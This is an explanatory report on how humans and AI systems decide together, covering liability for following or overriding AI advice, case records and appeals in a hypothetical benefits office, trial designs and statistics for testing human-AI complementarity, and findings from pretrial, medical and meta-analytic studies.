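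Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people judge accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice similarly. However, they treated differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent, which is about 0.8 points among the Americans. That is larger than the penalty they emphasise for rejecting standard advice, which was 0.71 points in the same group.

Radiologists face a similar penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had missed it too, or if they were told the AI's error rates.

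A follow-up with 282 mock jurors varied how many times the radiologist read a brain scan that the AI had flagged as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after. Both versions ended with the radiologist wrongly finding no bleeding. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7% of jurors sided against the radiologist after one reading and 52.9% after two. AuntMinnie attributes the higher figure to doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, but the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. The extra reading made the radiologist look more careful, though it didn't help the patient.

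People who oversee an AI also judge their own responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which a support system restricted which interventions an overseer could make, and was sometimes wrong. The restriction did not change how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI or its developer. If such a system makes overseers feel less responsible, they may not hold the AI or its developer more responsible in turn.

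### Following advice out of fear

Jurors' reactions give professionals a reason to follow an AI's advice whether or not it is right. A doctor who doubts the advice may reasonably expect more sympathy for following it than for rejecting it if the patient comes to harm. Albright similarly explains the Kentucky judges' behaviour by arguing that a lenient recommendation protects them from blame.

Fear of liability can also make people reject good advice. Legal scholars have argued that malpractice law discourages doctors from following unusual AI recommendations because courts favour standard care. A doctor who believes this may reject a recommendation that would have suited the patient. In experiments, however, mock jurors did not clearly penalise doctors for accepting unusual AI advice. The experiments measured judgments about fictional cases after harm had occurred, so they do not show how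 often real doctors reject advice because they fear liability.

In a benefits office, the mistakes that get caseworkers into trouble determine which recommendations they are afraid to override. Suppose auditors look for wrong payments but never for wrong refusals. Nervous caseworkers stop overriding recommendations to refuse, but still override recommendations to grant. In the worked example, 40 more eligible people are then refused the benefit, raising wrong refusals from 62 to 102. But the caseworkers also make 38 fewer wrong payments, so the number of right decisions falls only from 860 to 858, and a manager who monitored only accuracy would hardly notice. The office should therefore audit both kinds of mistake, and judge caseworkers on what they could reasonably have known rather than on how the case turned out.

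### Dividing the duties

Caseworkers have less to fear if the office decides in advance who is responsible for what. The table shows one possible way to divide these responsibilities, which are in addition to the legal duties described earlier.

| | Explains | Corrects | Bears the blame or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | What data the system takes, how often it errs and where it fails | Repairs faults and keeps old versions available for reviews | For faults it hid or should have found |
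| **Deploying body** | Why it uses the system and how much weight the output carries | Reopens cases, pays arrears and suspends the system if necessary | Always compensates the applicant, whoever made the mistake |
| **Manager** | The reasons for caseloads, targets and override rules | Changes working conditions that cause mistakes | For leaving too little time or punishing justified overrides |
| **Decision-maker** | Their own reasons in the case | Overrides wrong advice | For ignoring evidence they saw and had time to consider |

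The deploying body should compensate the applicant because it chose the system and made the decision in its own name. It can try to recover the money from the supplier afterwards. The applicant shouldn't have to work out which of them caused the mistake, or wait while they argue about it.

### One case record

To apply these rules, the office needs to know what happened in each case. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis-management technology, gives the example of logs that record what an operator could see when approving a decision. Recording this is essential for avoiding a moral crumple zone, because a log of only the caseworker's clicks would make every mistake look like the caseworker's.

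Here is a completed record for the applicant whose job had ended.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Model version** | 2.3 |
| **Inputs** | Income of 1,900 euros a month, household of typical size, three earlier claims |
| **Output** | 35% probability of eligibility, so "refuse" (the cut-off is 50%) |
| **What was displayed** | Red "refuse" label, with income and earlier claims as the main factors; no mention of the letter |
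| **Caseworker's first view** | Grant: "Job has ended, see letter" |
| **Final decision** | Refuse |
| **Reasons** | "Income too high for this household" |
| **Time spent** | 6 minutes before the output appeared, 20 seconds after |

The caseworker found the decisive fact but abandoned it within 20 seconds of seeing the label. If the record left out the first view and the two timestamps, the decision would look like an ordinary misjudgement about income. The written reason doesn't mention the AI, just as the analysts in the Anthropic trial seldom mentioned the agent's influence.

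The record also helps divide the blame. The caseworker had read the letter and should have acted on it. But whoever chose the input fields left out recent job losses, and nothing on the screen warned that the AI had not processed the letter. If the manager had set a target of 100 files that day, they would share the blame. A reviewer can rerun version 2.3 with a lower income to confirm that an up-to-date figure could have changed the recommendation.

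Software can fill in most of these fields, but the caseworker has to enter the first view and the reasons. If the office collects first views on only a sample of files, that field will be blank in the rest. The office should keep the records at least until the time for appeals has passed, which may be longer than the six months the AI Act requires for logs. It should also limit who can see the times, or caseworkers may leave files open just to look thorough.

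### When an applicant challenges the decision

Records and explanations do little for an applicant if nobody can act on them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls explanation without a reviewer or a remedy a "transparency fallacy".

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which parents faced fraud allegations for years, shows the harm this can do. TNO remarks that the supposedly meaningful human intervention was not very meaningful. Officials demanded large repayments over small mistakes, and some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. These parents couldn't tell whether an official had misread a form or applied a harsh rule, so they had little to base a challenge on. The Dutch government took political responsibility by resigning in January 2021, but its resignation didn't explain or correct the decisions made about individual families.

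In the hypothetical office, the refusal letter should give the actual reasons, the data behind them, the deadline for challenging the decision and the name of an official to contact. When the applicant objects, a different caseworker reviews the whole file and writes down an answer before seeing the AI's output or the first caseworker's decision. Otherwise the red label could influence the reviewer too. The reviewer then compares their answer with the record and decides. They need the authority to grant the benefit and order payment of the arrears without the first caseworker's consent. In this case, the reviewer reads the letter, grants the claim and tells the applicant what went wrong. If the reviewer upholds a refusal, they should answer the applicant's specific objections and explain how to appeal to an independent body.

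The office should then look for other applicants with the same problem. If only 20 of the 62 wrongly refused people object, correcting only those 20 cases leaves 42 eligible people without the benefit. Staff can compare the recorded inputs with the documents in each file to find every refusal in which the model did not receive a letter, and reopen those cases without waiting for an appeal. They may also find some of the mistakes that the caseworker and the AI both made.

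## Designing a test of whether the team decides better

Case records can explain why one applicant got the wrong decision, but they don't show whether the office should give its caseworkers AI advice at all. For that, the office has to know how the same applications would have turned out if the caseworkers or the AI had decided alone. It should plan the test before collecting any data, because choices it makes afterwards can change the result.

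### What counts as better

In the worked example the team makes the fewest mistakes, but a wrong refusal and a wrong grant do different kinds of harm.

| Way of deciding | Wrong refusals | Wrong grants | All mistakes | Cost if a wrong refusal counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 104 | 96 | 200 | 408 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 150 | 310 |
| Team | 62 | 78 | 140 | 264 |

Compared with the AI, the team wrongly refuses 18 fewer people and wrongly pays 8 more. It is therefore the better choice unless a wrong grant does more than 18 / 8 = 2.25 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A ministry that worries mainly about overpayments could give wrong grants more weight than that and prefer the AI. The office should write down its chosen weight before anyone sees the results.

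### Right answers and three arms

The office also needs a reference standard, a method for establishing the right answer. Two experienced reviewers could read each complete file independently, with a third settling any disagreement. They shouldn't see the AI's output or the original decision, because that could make both the AI and the team look more accurate than they are. Even careful reviewers may make too many mistakes for the test to detect a small difference. An error rate of 2% would mean 20 wrong answers in 1,000 files, twice the team's lead over the AI.

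Successful appeals are a poor substitute for such a review, because people who wrongly receive a benefit don't appeal, and many who wrongly lose one don't either.

The test compares the caseworker alone, the AI alone and the team. The AI alone doesn't need its own group of applicants, because the software can compute a recommendation for every file and hide it from the caseworkers working alone. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call this silent deployment in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. The office should score the AI on every file, including those with missing data, and at the cut-off it would use in practice.

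The AI system and the conditions in the unaided arm have to stay the same throughout the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials of AI assistance, and warns that suppliers may update the model partway through and that participants may use AI without permission. For example, a caseworker in the unaided arm might paste an applicant's letter into a chatbot and so decide with AI help.

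### Five designs

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same caseworkers decide each file unaided, then with advice | Needs the fewest files | A second look may help even without advice |
| Crossover: half the caseworkers start with advice and half without, then they swap | Balances the effect of practice and of a second look | Lessons from the advice carry over into unaided work |
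| Chance determines which files come with advice | Works on real decisions, with the same caseworkers in both arms | Advice on one file can affect decisions on others |
| Chance determines which caseworkers get advice | Measures the effect of having advice all the time | Imprecise unless many caseworkers take part |
| Caseworkers start, and perhaps stop, at random dates | Shows how the effect changes with use | Needs many caseworkers and a long trial |

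The first two designs are efficient because they compare two decisions on the same file, so differences in difficulty between files cancel out. If caseworkers decide all 1,000 files both with and without advice, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of the team's six-point lead over caseworkers alone is 1.1 points. If they decide 500 files with advice and another 500 without, the standard error is 2.4 points.

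The drawback of this efficient design is that people remember cases. A caseworker who missed a letter on the first reading may find it on the second, and the improvement would be wrongly attributed to the AI. Leaving several weeks between readings helps, as does a crossover, in which half the second readings are unaided. But a crossover can't remove the effects of learning. If the advice teaches a caseworker to check for recent job losses, their later unaided decisions improve too, and the measured benefit of the advice shrinks.

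Offices normally run these two designs on closed files, where a mistake harms nobody. However, caseworkers then know that it is a test, have no queue of applicants and can't phone anyone to clear up a doubt. They may also read every letter, which few of them could do when busy. Kelly and colleagues list short artificial tasks among the main reasons a trial's result may not hold elsewhere. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest testing in tiers: benchmarks of the AI alone for basic screening, simulated users for trying out designs quickly, and real participants for systems close to deployment. A benefits office could likewise start with closed files and move to live ones only if the results justify it.

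Randomising caseworkers instead of files creates a different problem, because decisions by the same person resemble each other. Suppose five caseworkers get advice, five don't, and each decides 100 files. If the correlation between the results of two files from the same caseworker is just 0.02, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.98

The standard error rises from 2.4 to 4.1 points, so a six-point lead could easily be chance. Adding files would hardly help, because with five caseworkers in each arm the standard error would stay above 3.3 points however many files they decided. An analyst who treated the 1,000 files as independent, despite the clustering by caseworker, would be far too certain of the result.

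The office should also allocate files to caseworkers at random. Otherwise, one arm may do better because it got easier files. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, similarly recommends assigning students in the treatment group to advisers at random, because researchers can then better separate the effect of the software from that of the adviser's discretion.

### When the advice changes the adviser's audience

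Randomising files gives each caseworker advice on some files and not on others. This works only if advice on one file does not affect how the caseworker handles the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this assumption. Someone who sees a score in only half of their cases may prefer a consistent routine and ignore the score in all of them.

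In one of Raji and Liu's models, people follow advice more readily the more often they receive it. Suppose a caseworker who disagrees with the AI follows it with a probability of 20% plus 40% times the share of files that come with advice. The probability is 40% when half the files come with advice and 60% when all of them do. A trial that gives advice on half the files would therefore measure only two thirds of the effect that the system will have on decisions once it covers every file. Raji and Liu also model the opposite case, in which people respond less the more warnings they receive. In that case, a trial that shows half the warnings overstates the effect.

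Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use. They distinguish four effects. A hypothetical result from the sixth month of a trial can illustrate them.

| Caseworker's history | Right decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had advice | 80% |
| Gets advice for the first time this month | 83% |
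| Has had advice all along | 86% |
| Had advice until now, when the office withdrew it | 78% |

The global effect compares constant advice with none, and is 6 points here. Caseworkers gain 3 of those points when they first use the system (the immediate effect) and another 3 as they get used to it (the habituation effect). The skilling effect compares caseworkers who lose the advice with those who never had it. It is −2 points here, which suggests that those who lost the advice have also lost some of their own ability.

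If advice harms decisions at first and helps later, caseworkers need practice before they use it on real applicants. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, they may be accepting all of the advice or ignoring all of it. The office can't tell which from the percentages, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. The reliance rates described earlier would also help.

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly assigns each caseworker to have advice always, never, from some month onwards, or until some month. A five-month trial has ten such patterns, so it needs at least ten caseworkers, and several times that many to estimate the effects with any precision. In a small office, it makes more sense to give a random half of the caseworkers advice throughout the trial, which measures the global effect more precisely but provides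 little information about the other three.

### When nobody can see the right answer

The benefits office can find the right answer by rereading the file, but a judge who sets bail is predicting what people would do if released, and some of them are never released. In an invented example, a judge sees 100 arrested people, releases 70 without bail and sets cash bail for the other 30, who must pay a deposit to get out. Police rearrest 14 of the 70 for a new crime.

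Those 14 releases were mistakes, at least in hindsight. We can't tell how many of the 30 needed cash bail, because we don't know what they would have done if the judge had released them without it. Anywhere from 0 to 30 of the bail orders could have been unnecessary, so the judge made between 14 and 44 mistakes. This is the selective labels problem mentioned earlier. Researchers can't solve it by assuming that the 30 would have behaved like the 70, since the judge considered them riskier, perhaps because of something in the courtroom that no database records.

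*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to compare a judge's decisions with and without advice despite this gap. Suppose a judge decides the cases of 200 people and sees a risk score for 100 of them, chosen at random.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then rearrested | 14 | 15 |
| Released, not rearrested | 56 | 59 |
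| Cash bail | 30 | 26 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number, *N*, who would stay out of trouble if released. Without the score, the judge releases 56 of them and so imposes unnecessary cash bail on *N* − 56. With the score, the judge releases 59 and imposes it on *N* − 59. *N* is unknown but cancels out when we subtract, so the score prevents three unnecessary bail orders. It also leads to one more release that ends in a rearrest, so the judge makes two fewer mistakes in total.

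The general version defines the expected loss of a way of deciding as

share of wrong releases + ℓ × share of unnecessary bail orders

where ℓ is the harm of an unnecessary bail order relative to that of a wrong release. The effect of the score on this loss is

(change in releases followed by rearrest) − ℓ × (change in releases not followed by rearrest)

Both changes are visible in court records. In the example, the effect is 1 − 3ℓ per 100 people, so the score helps if an unnecessary bail order is more than a third as bad as a wrong release. (The published article reverses a sign in one step of this derivation. Its theorem is right, as is the same step in the longer version, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).)

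Ben-Michael and colleagues' method assumes that chance determines which cases come with a score, and that every case could come with or without one. It also assumes that the score affects an arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if the judge told people their scores and frightened some of them into behaving. A score in one case must also not influence the judge in another. The method doesn't assume anything about how the judge weighs the evidence, which is a considerable advantage over older methods.

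Ben-Michael and colleagues define a right decision only by what a person would do if released without a deposit. If someone pays cash bail and commits a crime anyway, the bail order still counts as correct, even though it achieved nothing. They acknowledge this and explain that a fuller definition would require stronger assumptions.

Estimating the performance of the risk score alone is harder, because no court let it decide. We learn whether releasing someone was a mistake only if the judge released them, so the outcome is missing when the score favours release but the judge imposes cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a best and a worst case for the score. The best case assumes that nobody in this group would have committed a crime if released, and the worst case assumes that everybody would have. The fewer people there are in the group, the closer together the two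 bounds are.

### The pretrial trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this framework to their own trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment scores a person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, and a fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation. According to Raji and Liu, one judge took part and saw the assessment only in even-numbered cases. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

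| | Assessment hidden (943 cases) | Assessment shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and assessment both for release | 510 | 543 |
| Judge for release, assessment for cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge for cash bail, assessment for release | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and assessment both for cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The assessment did influence the judge, whose agreement with it rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). But the judge imposed cash bail about as often as before, so the advice mainly changed which defendants had to pay.

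That reshuffling did not measurably improve the decisions. The judge's overall error rate was about the same with and without the assessment, and neither wrong releases nor unnecessary bail orders changed significantly. The same was true for men, women, white people and non-white people separately, and the 2024 version reports similar results for missed court dates and violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise, but present the analysis as an illustration of the method because it covers only about 40% of the trial's cases.

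The table helps show that the assessment alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. In cases where the judge did not see the assessment, it favoured cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released, and release for 89 people on whom the judge imposed cash bail. Even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble without it, the assessment would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail as long as more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble after being released.

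Whether the assessment is worse overall depends on ℓ. For new crimes, the data favour the judge over the assessment when an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrong release. Below that, the comparison is ambiguous, and the data do not favour the assessment at any weight between 0.01 and 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues summarise this as a preference for the judge when the two harms are "about the same", which overstates the case for the judge because the overall result is ambiguous at equal weights. Llama 3, which the researchers gave the same information, was also harsher than the judge, but it is an old open language model, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

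They also looked for cases in which the judge should see the assessment. Under the best simple rule, the judge would see it only for people who had fairly high scores for both missing court and committing new crimes, as well as a warning of violence. This rule would have reduced the rate of mistakes by about one percentage point.

The most doubtful assumption is that cases don't influence each other, since a single judge saw the assessment in alternate cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited the analysis to first arrests to make the assumption more credible, and an earlier test on the trial's data had found no sign of such influence. Raji and Liu reply that this test changes which cases come with an assessment but still gives one to half of them. If the judge's attitude depends on that share, the reshuffled data look just like the real data, so the test can't detect the influence.

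To see how much this could matter, Raji and Liu simulated several judges on the trial's data and varied the share of cases in which each saw the assessment. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly changed for white men. They assumed how the judges would respond, so the simulation shows how sensitive such a trial could be, not how biased this one was. Results from one judge also can't show how much judges differ. A second trial that randomised judges would address both objections.

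### Why both comparisons must pass

To show complementarity, the benefits office needs two tests, because the team (86% right) has to beat both the caseworkers (80%) and the AI (85%). When all three arms decide the same files, only those on which two arms differ carry any information about which is better. The team is right and the AI wrong on 70 files, and the reverse is true on 60. The standard error of the difference is

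√((0.070 + 0.060 − 0.010²) / 1,000) = 0.0114, or 1.1 points

For the comparison with the caseworkers, the corresponding counts are 90 and 30, and the standard error is again 1.1 points.

| Comparison | Lead | Standard error | Lower bound (one-sided, 95%) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team against caseworkers | 6 points | 1.1 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Team against AI | 1 point | 1.1 | −0.9 | No |

The lower bound is the lead minus 1.645 standard errors, and a comparison passes if that bound is above zero. The office has good evidence that advice helps its caseworkers, but not that caseworkers with advice do better than the AI alone. They still might, because the data are consistent with the team being anywhere from about one point worse than the AI to about three points better.

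Whether the team passes the test depends on how the office weighs mistakes. If a wrong refusal counts three times as much as a wrong grant, the team's weighted error score is 46 points per 1,000 files lower than the AI's, with a standard error of 25, which is just enough to pass. An office that chose the weight after seeing the results could therefore choose one that produced the verdict it wanted.

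The office can run both tests without a correction and keep the risk of a false declaration at or below 5%, because it declares complementarity only if both pass. A stricter standard is usually needed when passing *either* test is enough, since each test adds another chance of a false success. If the team is really no better than the AI, a false declaration requires the comparison with the AI to pass by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the team to beat the caseworkers as well can only make a false declaration rarer. The same reasoning holds if the team is really no better than the caseworkers.

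The drawback is that a true success is harder to establish. The number of files needed for one comparison is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × variance per file / lead²

where 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the lead. For the team and the AI, this gives 6.18 × 0.13 / 0.01², or about 8,000 files. With only 1,000, a real one-point lead would pass about 22% of the time. The comparison with the caseworkers is almost certain to pass with 8,000 files, so it adds nothing to the total. When both leads are small, though, two tests that each have an 80% chance could both pass as rarely as 64% of the time if they were independent, and the office should plan for a higher chance on each.

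Kelly and colleagues would use a 0.5% level instead of 5% for novel claims about cause and effect, which raises the number of files needed to detect a one-point lead to about 15,000. Few offices can review that many, so they might reasonably ask whether a one-point lead matters to them. Detecting a three-point lead at the 5% level, with the same amount of disagreement, takes only about 900 files.

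### Replaying a sample of the work

An office that uses an AI system on every file sees only the team's decisions. To learn what a caseworker would have decided alone, it has to give the file to someone who hasn't seen the system's advice. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, call this a replay and propose a method, TEAM-DESIGN, for choosing which tasks to replay with the person alone and which with the AI alone.

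It starts with a pilot in which all three arms handle the same tasks. From the pilot, the method learns to predict how each member would do alone, given information such as the type of task. For every later task, it estimates the team's gain over one member as

*T* − *m* − (*R* / *q*) × (*Y* − *m*)

*T* is the team's result, and *m* is the member's predicted result. *R* is 1 if the office replays the task and 0 if not, and *q* is the probability of a replay. *Y* is the member's actual result, which matters only if there is a replay.

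Suppose the team got a file right (*T* = 1), the prediction for the caseworker alone is *m* = 0.8, and the chance of a replay is one in four. Without a replay, the estimated gain is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If there is a replay and the caseworker alone is also right, the estimate is 0.2 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.6. The estimate is therefore 0.2 three times out of four and −0.6 once, which averages to zero, the true gain on this file. If the caseworker alone would have been wrong, the estimate with a replay is 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4, and the average is 1, again the true gain. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it.

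The method then chooses the replay probabilities by a square-root rule:

*q* = √(λ × *s* / (η × *d*² × *c*))

Here *s* measures how badly the pilot predicts the member's result on this kind of task, *d* is the team's estimated lead over that member, and *c* is the cost of the replay. If the office requires a minimum lead, *d* is the estimated lead minus that minimum. The method adjusts λ to divide weight between the two comparisons and η to keep total spending within the budget. It also keeps each replay's probability between a small minimum and 1. Other things being equal, a replay that costs four times as much is half as likely. The method assigns more replays to tasks with unpredictable results and to the comparison in which the team's lead is small. Khosravi and Huo prove that the rule makes the harder of the two comparisons as easy to settle as the budget allows.

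They tested it on simulated software tasks, with 500 in the pilot and 3,000 in the evaluation. When replays cost the same, the budget was 1,200 replays. The standard method, Neyman allocation, is based on predictability and cost but not the size of the lead. The table shows how often each method led to the conclusion that the team beat both members.

| Scenario | TEAM-DESIGN | Standard method | Equal replay |
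|---|---|---|---|
| Leads of 4 and 16 points | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Leads of 4 and 4 points | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| Leads of 4 and 16 points, human replays cost five times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| No real lead over the person | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |

In the last row the conclusion is false, and all three methods reach it less often than the permitted 5%. The new method helps when one comparison is clearly harder, because it moves replays to that comparison. It does worse when the two are equally hard. Most of that loss comes from noise in the pilot, which can make one comparison look harder than it is. With the true values instead of the pilot's estimates, the same rule reaches 44.3% in the balanced case. The advantage also disappears in small evaluations. With 1,000 tasks, the new and standard methods both succeeded about 30% of the time.

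The budget leaves out the pilot, in which the office pays for all three arms on every task. The method also assumes that somebody knows whether the team's own decision was right. For a coding agent, automatic tests may check this cheaply, while running the agent again without its engineer costs money. In the benefits office, the AI's recommendation is already on record for every file, so replaying the AI costs nothing, but the careful review is expensive. TEAM-DESIGN would therefore help little with the one comparison this office has failed to settle.

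Replaying the person alone may also make the team look better than it would against caseworkers who had never used the system. After a year with the system, a caseworker may have become worse at deciding without it, and the replay then shows how the office would do if it switched the system off tomorrow.

### Groups, time and workload

An average gain can hide harm to one group, so the plan should specify in advance the groups, the fairness measure and the number of cases needed. Kelly and colleagues say that sample size needs particular attention when testing for differences between groups. In the office's data, for example, with 400 eligible people in each group, the team's gap of 8.5 points in wrong refusals has a standard error of 1.9, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

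It is much harder to tell whether the advice widened the caseworkers' own gap, which is 6 points without advice and 8.5 with it. If each arm had different files, with 400 eligible people from each group, the 2.5-point change would have a standard error of about 3 points. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 3,600 eligible people per group in each arm, or roughly 18,000 applications. An office that can't collect that many should report the range of changes that fit its data, and not conclude that the advice had no effect on the gap.

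The usual warning about multiple tests applies here. If the office tests five groups and reports harm wherever a result reaches the 5% level, it would raise at least one false alarm about 23% of the time when no group is harmed and the tests are independent. It can use a stricter level, or choose one main comparison and treat the rest as leads to investigate.

Kulveit and colleagues would measure time, mental effort and people's sense of control alongside accuracy. An office may see a small gain in accuracy differently once it counts the time spent. If caseworkers spend six minutes on each file, 1,000 files take 100 hours. The team gets ten more of them right than the AI alone, so each extra right decision takes ten hours of work. Human review has other purposes, including the legal ones described earlier, but the office should know how much time the added accuracy takes.

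A fall in the average time per file is ambiguous, because caseworkers may be saving time by not opening letters. The office should compare times separately for files with and without letters, and for files the AI got right and files it got wrong. It should also count the hours that reviewers and appeal staff spend correcting mistakes.

Mental effort is harder to measure from a log, but caseworkers in both arms can rate it on a short scale after each batch. If advised caseworkers find the work easier and decide just as well, the advice is still useful. Managers may then be tempted to raise the daily quota. If they plan to, some caseworkers in the trial should work at the higher quota, because results from the old one may not hold when people have less time to disagree with the advice.

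## What trials in medicine, child protection and other fields have found

Few offices can run a trial large enough to compare a human-machine team with the person alone and the AI alone, so most have to rely partly on experiments done elsewhere. Hundreds of these experiments now exist, but most took place in laboratories and measured only whether AI helped people, not how well the AI did alone.

### Averages across hundreds of experiments

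*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team. The paper put the results on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

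On average, human-machine teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or machine alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The second result varied with the task and with whether the person or the machine was better.

| Experiments | Team compared with the better member (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
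| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines inspiration, which people can supply, with routine filling-in that an AI can do. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

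An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues illustrates how a team's accuracy depends on whether the people or the AI are better at the task. They used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

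That is plausible, but arithmetic explains part of the pattern. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Any useful advice therefore makes the team better than both members when the person is the stronger one, but when the AI is stronger, the advice must first close the whole gap between them. In the experiments where the AI was stronger, teams scored 0.74 above people alone and 0.54 below the AI, so the advice closed a little over half of the gap.

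The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams because Vaccaro and colleagues compared each team with whichever member scored higher in that experiment. When two members are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck, so the average loss may be smaller than −0.23. They also acknowledge that they left out tasks that neither member could do alone, and that researchers may have chosen tasks unlike those in real workplaces. The results varied so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts the result in any particular office.

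Most of the AI systems in that analysis predate the current generation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

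The second figure comes from only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten included the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, so it does not establish that teams have got worse since 2024. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated work, though a second AI found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in its own sample of 30.

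In the newer experiments, teams did better when people and AI did different parts of the task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the papers in the 2024 study, offers a possible reason for the mixed results. Explanations were associated with teams outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone when participants learned whether their answers had been right, but with teams failing to do so when participants didn't. Because this comparison is between different experiments, other differences between them may explain the result. Most of the experiments gave participants no feedback, and a caseworker who never hears what happened to a refused applicant also gets none.

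### Clinicians, coders and their AI systems

The general pattern is particularly clear in a reanalysis by Khosravi and Huo of two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. It covers 8,723 readings, each by one clinician of one case. The clinicians and the AI gave the probability that a disease was present, which Khosravi and Huo scored as

1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not. Someone who says 70% scores 0.91 if the patient has the disease and 0.51 if not.

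| Setting | Assisted clinician compared with clinician alone | Assisted clinician compared with AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | +0.0056 | −0.0175 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.0024 | −0.0143 | 14% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | +0.0185 | −0.0246 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.0106 | −0.0157 | 40% |
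| Melanoma, AI advice | +0.0836 | −0.0206 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI advice with explanations | +0.0713 | −0.0328 | 68% |

The last column shows the clinicians' gain from AI assistance as a share of the AI's lead over unaided clinicians. In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored higher than clinicians alone and lower than the AI alone. For chest X-rays with a patient history, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

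Radiologists seem to have come closer to the AI's performance when they had the patient's history, which gave them information that is not in the image. Without the history, the AI led unaided radiologists by 0.0231 in one design and 0.0431 in the other. With it, the AI still led by 0.0167 and 0.0263. These leads are 28% and 39% smaller, although some of the narrowing could be chance. In the melanoma study, clinicians scored slightly lower when the advice came with explanations. Khosravi and Huo do not test that difference, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

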